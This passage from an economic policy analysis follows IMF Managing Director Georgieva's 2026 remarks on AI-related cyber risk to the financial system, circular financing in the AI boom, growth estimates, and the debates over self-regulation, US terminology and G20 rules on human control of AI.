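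She also told governments to make room in their budgets for fixing software. "Recognize that patching costs money," she said. She did not name an amount or say who should pay for countries that have no such room. The advice was awkward even for European governments, which she criticised on the same visit because most of their help with energy bills was not "temporary and targeted". A low-income country that is already cutting spending would have to weigh software repairs against the electricity and schooling she had told it to put first.

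In Brussels, Georgieva described the danger of the AI investment boom turning into a bust as "low probability, very high impact". She gave no probability for a cyberattack on the financial system, but her remark about weaknesses, "it will be utilized", suggests she thought attempts were close to certain.

### What regulators did, and what poorer countries received

The first responses were mostly meetings, exercises and warnings. By June, the ECB was running cybersecurity exercises, and Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom had asked for briefings on Mythos. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk to "severe" that month. It then told authorities to consider frontier models in their supervision, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

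Concern kept growing over the summer. In July, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) listed deeper international cooperation on cyber defence as one of three priorities for central banks. By the end of August, Andrew Bailey had told G20 finance ministers that the Financial Stability Board, which he chairs and which coordinates financial regulators, was more worried about AI-driven cyberattacks than about any other threat to stability (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*).

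Access to the defensive tools was more contentious. Project Glasswing began with 12 founding partners and $100 million in credits for using Mythos. According to GMA News' *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats*, the consortium consisted of major US firms, and foreign companies might miss out on vital preparations. Stan reports that euro-area finance ministers demanded access after discovering that no EU institution could see what Mythos was finding. Even the euro area had to ask, so low-income countries were in a much weaker position, and there is no sign that any of them had gained access by June.

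They may have benefited indirectly. When a partner finds a flaw in common software and the maker releases a repair, users everywhere can install it. Anthropic also gave $4 million towards the security of open-source software. Sharing repairs is safer than sharing the model, which could leak. But Adrian and colleagues warn that institutions in emerging and developing economies may be slow to install repairs because they have fewer specialists. Many also rely on small vendors for custom financial software. AI is less effective at attacking such software, but the vendors take longer to fix it, and nobody in Project Glasswing has an obvious reason to check it.

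The staff note therefore recommends focusing scarce computing power and frontier AI tools on this software, and giving supervisors better information about threats. The IMF can train the supervisors itself, but access to the tools depends on the companies that own them and the governments that can influence those companies.

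## August to December 2026: the Bangkok meetings and the dispute over who should set the rules

By August 2026, Georgieva was describing the AI investment boom and the energy shock from the war in the Middle East as two main forces affecting the world economy. At a roundtable with reporters in Washington on 25 August, she called the contest between them "a tug of war". The outcome in each country depended on its exposure to energy disruptions, its economic weaknesses and its place in the AI supply chain. She said that "significant unknowns" surrounded AI's future effects and that the risk of falling behind was "most profound" in developing economies, according to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026).

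She developed the point in Singapore on 7 October, a week before the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok. "Love it, hate it or fear it, AI is here," she said. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and other economies with strong technology sectors were benefiting, but the boom was bypassing most others. Those others still pay more for fuel, fertiliser and food, because AI's demand for energy pushes up prices. The war was probably the larger cause of high prices that year, but if AI also raises their costs, poorer countries have a stronger claim to help than if they were only missing out on the boom.

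The "tough political choices" Georgieva had in mind in her speech were mostly about public debt and inflation, although the headline of Fortune's *IMF chief slams' cowardice to make 'tough political choices' on AI* (2026) suggests they were about AI policy. On AI, she asked governments to regulate it well, train workers and make labour markets more flexible, among other things.

### Three principles for governments

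In her essay of 15 October, *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva gave policymakers three principles. The first is to keep the economy and the financial system stable. Regulators can use existing tools, such as capital requirements and limits on how much a bank lends to one group of borrowers, and should test whether banks could withstand a cyberattack. Finance ministries should also review their medium-term budgets, because AI may raise growth but could reduce income from work, which governments tax.

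The second principle is to help firms adopt AI and create new products. Her list includes networks, skills, private risk capital and insolvency laws that let failed firms close. It also includes electricity, because by 2030 data centres will need more power than Japan uses today. The third principle is to support workers through unemployment insurance, retraining and a tax system that neither favours nor impedes automation.

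All three are economic principles for governments. They include no guidance for AI developers and do not provide the ethical foundation that, in New Delhi, she had called the most important thing. For frontier models, she recommended coordination among governments, AI companies and others.

She was equally restrained about the IMF's role, saying it would keep to its core mandate and lend only "when necessary". If investors fled a country after a crash in AI shares and left it short of foreign currency, the IMF could lend to it as in any other crisis.

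### How losses on AI could spread abroad

Georgieva takes the possibility of a crash seriously. The hyperscalers, which run the largest data centres, issued less than 1 percent of new investment-grade bonds two years ago and now issue 10 percent. They also invest in frontier AI laboratories, which then buy computing capacity from them.

If a hyperscaler invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory spends $8 billion of it renting the hyperscaler's data centres, the hyperscaler reports $8 billion in sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. If the laboratory never finds enough customers, the hyperscaler loses both its investment and one of its largest buyers. The IMF estimates such circular financing at slightly more than $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it from debt, according to a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *全球央行迎宏观调控新课题，潘功胜、IMF总裁共议AI挑战*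 (杜, 2026).

Georgieva writes in her essay that share prices could fall if AI developers' revenue or earnings disappoint, or after an alarming incident such as a cyberattack or a failure involving a frontier model. The companies' debts and their dependence on each other would make the fall worse. Because investors in many countries own AI assets, "the losses could spread around the world." In Singapore she had pointed in particular to foreign holdings of American shares.

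Low-income countries probably own few of those shares, but a bust could still hurt them even if the boom passed them by. They could lose export sales as richer customers cut spending, and nervous lenders could charge them higher interest.

This danger comes from the way companies pay for AI, and it would exist even if every model were safe. Rules on testing models would do little to reduce it, except by making an alarming incident less likely. Financial regulation would do more, and the IMF already advises on that.

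### Half a point of growth, or almost one

The essay estimates that AI could raise global growth by "half a percentage point annually over the next decade." Eleven months earlier in Johannesburg, Georgieva had told G20 leaders that AI could add "almost 1 percent" to growth. The IMF appears to have cut its estimate nearly in half.

It probably had not. In *To Share and to Learn*, two weeks after Johannesburg, Georgieva (2025) returned to her earlier range of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year. The figure in the October essay is close to the middle of that range, 0.45, and the figure in the Johannesburg speech is the top. Both seem to describe AI's addition to yearly growth, but only the essay states a period and specifies that its figure is for the whole world.

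The choice matters because growth compounds. An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would leave the world economy about 1 percent larger after 10 years. An extra half point would make it 5 percent larger, and a full point about 10 percent.

In the boom of 2026, building data centres is raising demand, mainly in the United States and in the Asian countries that supply the hardware. This effect is already visible in the data, but neither figure measures it. The half point is a forecast of a later effect, which would come if businesses learn to produce more with AI.

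A world average also obscures the outlook for the countries Georgieva worries about most. Sub-Saharan Africa could gain 4 percent over a decade, according to the IMF's July 2026 paper by Schindler and colleagues. That is about 0.4 points a year, not far below the world figure, but almost all of it depends on better electricity, internet access and skills.

### Paying for networks in Africa

Drawing on the July paper, Georgieva argues in her essay that African governments should attract private money for AI infrastructure by improving conditions for business and offering "targeted" subsidies and guarantees. She recommends public investment in AI research only for countries with strong governance and capable administrations.

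A guarantee works like insurance. A bank may refuse to lend $100 million for a fibre network because it doubts that enough customers will sign up. If the government promises to cover half of any loss, the bank risks only $50 million and may agree. The government pays nothing at first, which suits a country with little to spend. But if the network fails, the government has to pay its share all at once, possibly in a recession when other guaranteed projects are failing too. A government that follows this advice has to count the promises as part of its debt risk, and Georgieva was telling governments that week to reduce their debts.

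New outside funding would make the choice easier. At the end of the Bangkok meetings, Georgieva announced that 10 partners had promised more than $100 million for capacity development, according to the Chinese news item *国际货币基金组织总裁：秋季年会达成三项核心共识* (钛媒体, 2026). The money is meant to strengthen policymaking in general and will pay for trainers and advisers rather than power lines. *IMF chief flags 'optimism', 'worry' after Bangkok annual meetings* (Ammon News, 2026) reports that she also spoke of a "relentless pursuit of more resources for low-income countries", but she was referring to countries struggling with energy prices and inflation.

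### The panel of 16 October

The day after her essay appeared, Georgieva discussed AI in Bangkok with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, and Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada. She compared AI development to a Formula 1 race without barriers to protect the spectators. She said the industry might be giving humanity its biggest gift, but "if the car runs over people, that gift may not be ..."

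Without safeguards, Georgieva said, "the risks may exceed the opportunities." She repeated that AI needs an ethical foundation and doubted that society had one. She backed self-regulation by the industry, saying governments were badly placed to regulate or oversee a field that changes constantly. AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026) reports her view that companies should engage with society as they set their rules, and that the countries with the biggest AI sectors, including the United States, China and India, should take part along with countries in the AI supply chain.

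Clark thought her picture was too mild. He described "Formula 1 at night without maybe brakes in the cars", and said the toys he buys for his children are more regulated than the AI he works on. *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "it cannot only be companies making these decisions." Anthropic tests its systems and publishes details, but Clark did not think this should be completely voluntary. He said yes when asked whether he favoured regulation by the countries that produce AI.

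It is odd that an AI executive is asking for regulation while the head of a public institution defends self-regulation. Clark's company has an interest in regulation, partly because big companies can afford to comply with rules that would burden small ones. Careful testing also takes time and money, and a rival can gain by skipping it unless a rule applies to both companies. This second reason is also a sound public-interest argument for binding standards.

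Georgieva is right that officials struggle to keep up. A law that prescribed particular tests in 2024 would have missed much of what models could do in 2026. That is a reason to let specialists update the tests, but not a reason to let companies decide whether they have passed. A government could require developers to show an outside examiner that a model does not help criminals attack banks, and let specialists choose the methods.

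Finance also changes quickly, and Georgieva recommends capital requirements and resilience tests for it rather than self-regulation. IMF staff had also asked for coordinated safety evaluations of AI systems.

She may have wanted self-regulation only for the development of models, with governments regulating their use, although she does not make this distinction in the published reports. This interpretation would fit her statement on the same panel, in AsiaOne's paraphrase, that people need "adequate regulation" as well as electricity and digital infrastructure to benefit from AI.

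Common standards for testing AI might offer a middle way. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told a meeting of the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, that he was more optimistic than a month earlier that countries would agree on such standards. A supervisor in Kenya could then use a test done in Britain. It would be harder for countries to agree on who must test a model, or which result should keep it off the market.

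### Countries outside the supply chain

In Johannesburg, Georgieva had wanted the UN to lead a common platform for ethics and regulation. The group she described in Bangkok was much smaller. Reports of the panel do not mention the UN, so she may have changed her mind or been thinking of two stages.

A small group of countries and the UN could work together. A few countries control most of the companies, chips and data centres, and an agreement without them would have little effect. They could settle technical standards quickly, while the UN's scientific panel supplied evidence and other governments gave their views through its dialogue. But if the UN discussed the standards only after the small group had set them, most countries would be commenting on decisions already made. That would be hard to reconcile with Georgieva's wish, expressed at Cambridge in 2024, for developing countries to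 have more of a say.

The countries outside the supply chain are also the ones Georgieva had described a week earlier as missing the boom. They would benefit from safer models, as they do from safer aircraft built elsewhere, but they would have less say over what the tests cover, such as whether a model behaves safely in Swahili or can break into a small bank's custom software. If the supply chain is defined to include mining the metals in chips and batteries, several African countries would qualify.

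On jobs, Georgieva gave much the same account as in New Delhi and called the net effect positive. She was less confident in her essay, where she wrote that it was "still too early to predict the toll on employment." IMF research the essay cited found that employers' demand had fallen about 10 percent in the most exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific. Macklem, like Georgieva in New Delhi, compared AI to global trade, and warned of a backlash if governments did not help those who lost out.

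### The American objection

Erin Browne, the US Treasury's undersecretary for international affairs, thought the IMF was too fixated on risks. She wanted it to give more weight to positive shocks, such as AI.

The IMF had acknowledged the good news. In October 2025 it forecast that the world economy would grow 3.1 percent in 2026, and a year later its forecast was the same despite the energy shock. Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026) reports that Georgieva gave much of the credit to AI investment in her speech to the IMF's governors. But Browne had a fair point about the balance. Georgieva estimated the gain at half a point a year but didn't estimate the dangers, so nobody could check her warning that risks "may exceed the opportunities". Delay also does harm, especially to poor countries if AI can make up for missing doctors and teachers.

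However, the IMF has to lend when things go wrong, so it has good reason to study how they might. The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik told Reuters that if the productivity gains arrive, many workers may lose their jobs, and if they don't, spending on data centres could end in a financial crash.

The US government also wanted to change the name of the technology. In September, the State Department ordered diplomats in its international organisations bureau to say "super intelligence", following President Donald Trump's example, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). In Bangkok, Browne sought to have the term used in the statement of the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), the ministers and central bank governors who steer the IMF. She called spreading the term a US priority, and the US government hoped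 its G20 presidency would help, according to 金融界's *美国推动全球“AI”改口“SI”，谋求写入国际货币基金组织声明* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

Others were unconvinced. Germany's finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, said he would keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Bailey joked about "the artist formerly known as AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so if the word also covers a bank's chatbot, readers of an official text cannot tell which systems its warnings concern.

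The members settled on the term "advanced intelligence technologies", and their final statement does not mention artificial intelligence. The committee's chair, the Saudi finance minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan, said all members had agreed to the wording. The statement says the technologies are boosting investment and trade, but that their uncertain impact, together with rising bond yields, "could amplify macro-financial vulnerabilities", according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks* (2026).

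The passages quoted there contain no request for rules or guardrails. A year earlier, in Business Report's (2025) paraphrase, the committee had named AI among several emerging risks and called for stronger oversight of weaknesses in the financial system. Georgieva described a broader consensus in her closing remarks in Bangkok. According to 钛媒体, she said participants generally agreed that AI needed guardrails and closer cooperation between governments, companies and international bodies. That may well have been the mood of the meetings, but the members endorsed the statement, not her summary.

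### The conference with China's central bank

On 3 December, Georgieva opened a conference on AI, monetary policy and financial stability that the IMF held with the People's Bank of China. The Bank for International Settlements, the monetary authorities of Hong Kong and Macao, academics and companies also took part, according to 第一财经's *中国人民银行和国际货币基金组织联合举办“人工智能、货币政策和金融稳定”高级别会议* (2026).

She asked the participants how monetary policy should respond when AI investment may raise prices now and higher productivity may lower them later, how countries should deal with the new risks to financial stability, and whether regulators' tools can keep up. She suggested that central banks plan for several scenarios instead of relying on one forecast. She also added a danger to those in her October essay: herding, in which AI agents trading in the markets all buy or sell together. She doubted whether capital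 requirements for banks were strong and broad enough, since more lending now happens outside banks.

She said no country could answer these questions alone in a network with almost no borders, according to *IMF总裁：AI狂飙时代，货币政策与金融防线如何重塑？* (葛, 2026). Her argument is most convincing for the second and third questions, because lenders, software suppliers and attackers all operate across borders. Each central bank still sets its own interest rates, though it can learn from the others. Her questions do not cover most of what Clark wanted standards for, such as whether a frontier model is safe to release.

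Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, shared her concern about losses crossing borders. He said AI investment in some countries relied heavily on risky borrowing and lending outside the banking system, and that some large AI companies had in effect become financial firms by funding smaller AI companies. He added that Chinese developers relied more on selling shares. The comparison is favorable to China, but it is consistent with the IMF's worry about debt and circular financing. That China and the IMF could discuss these risks in such detail suggests that cooperation is easier to begin on finance than on ethics.

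### The G20 in 2026 and 2027

The United States, which holds the G20 presidency in 2026, has given AI rules little priority. In an October statement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the presidency's priorities as productivity, global imbalances, private sector engagement, financial literacy, sovereign debt and innovation in finance. AI is not on the list, though it could come up under several of these. Bessent also praised the IMF for "getting back to basics" and said new priorities should mean doing less lower-value work, as *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports. Georgieva would find it easier to defend to him her promise to stay within the IMF's core mandate than a campaign for AI ethics.

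Britain has different plans for its presidency in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

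Independent checks would go further than the self-regulation Georgieva supported in Bangkok. The G20 also includes the three countries she named and the African Union, which gives African governments a collective seat. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block or weaken the compact. Its declarations are not binding, so even a strong text would leave each government to pass its own laws.
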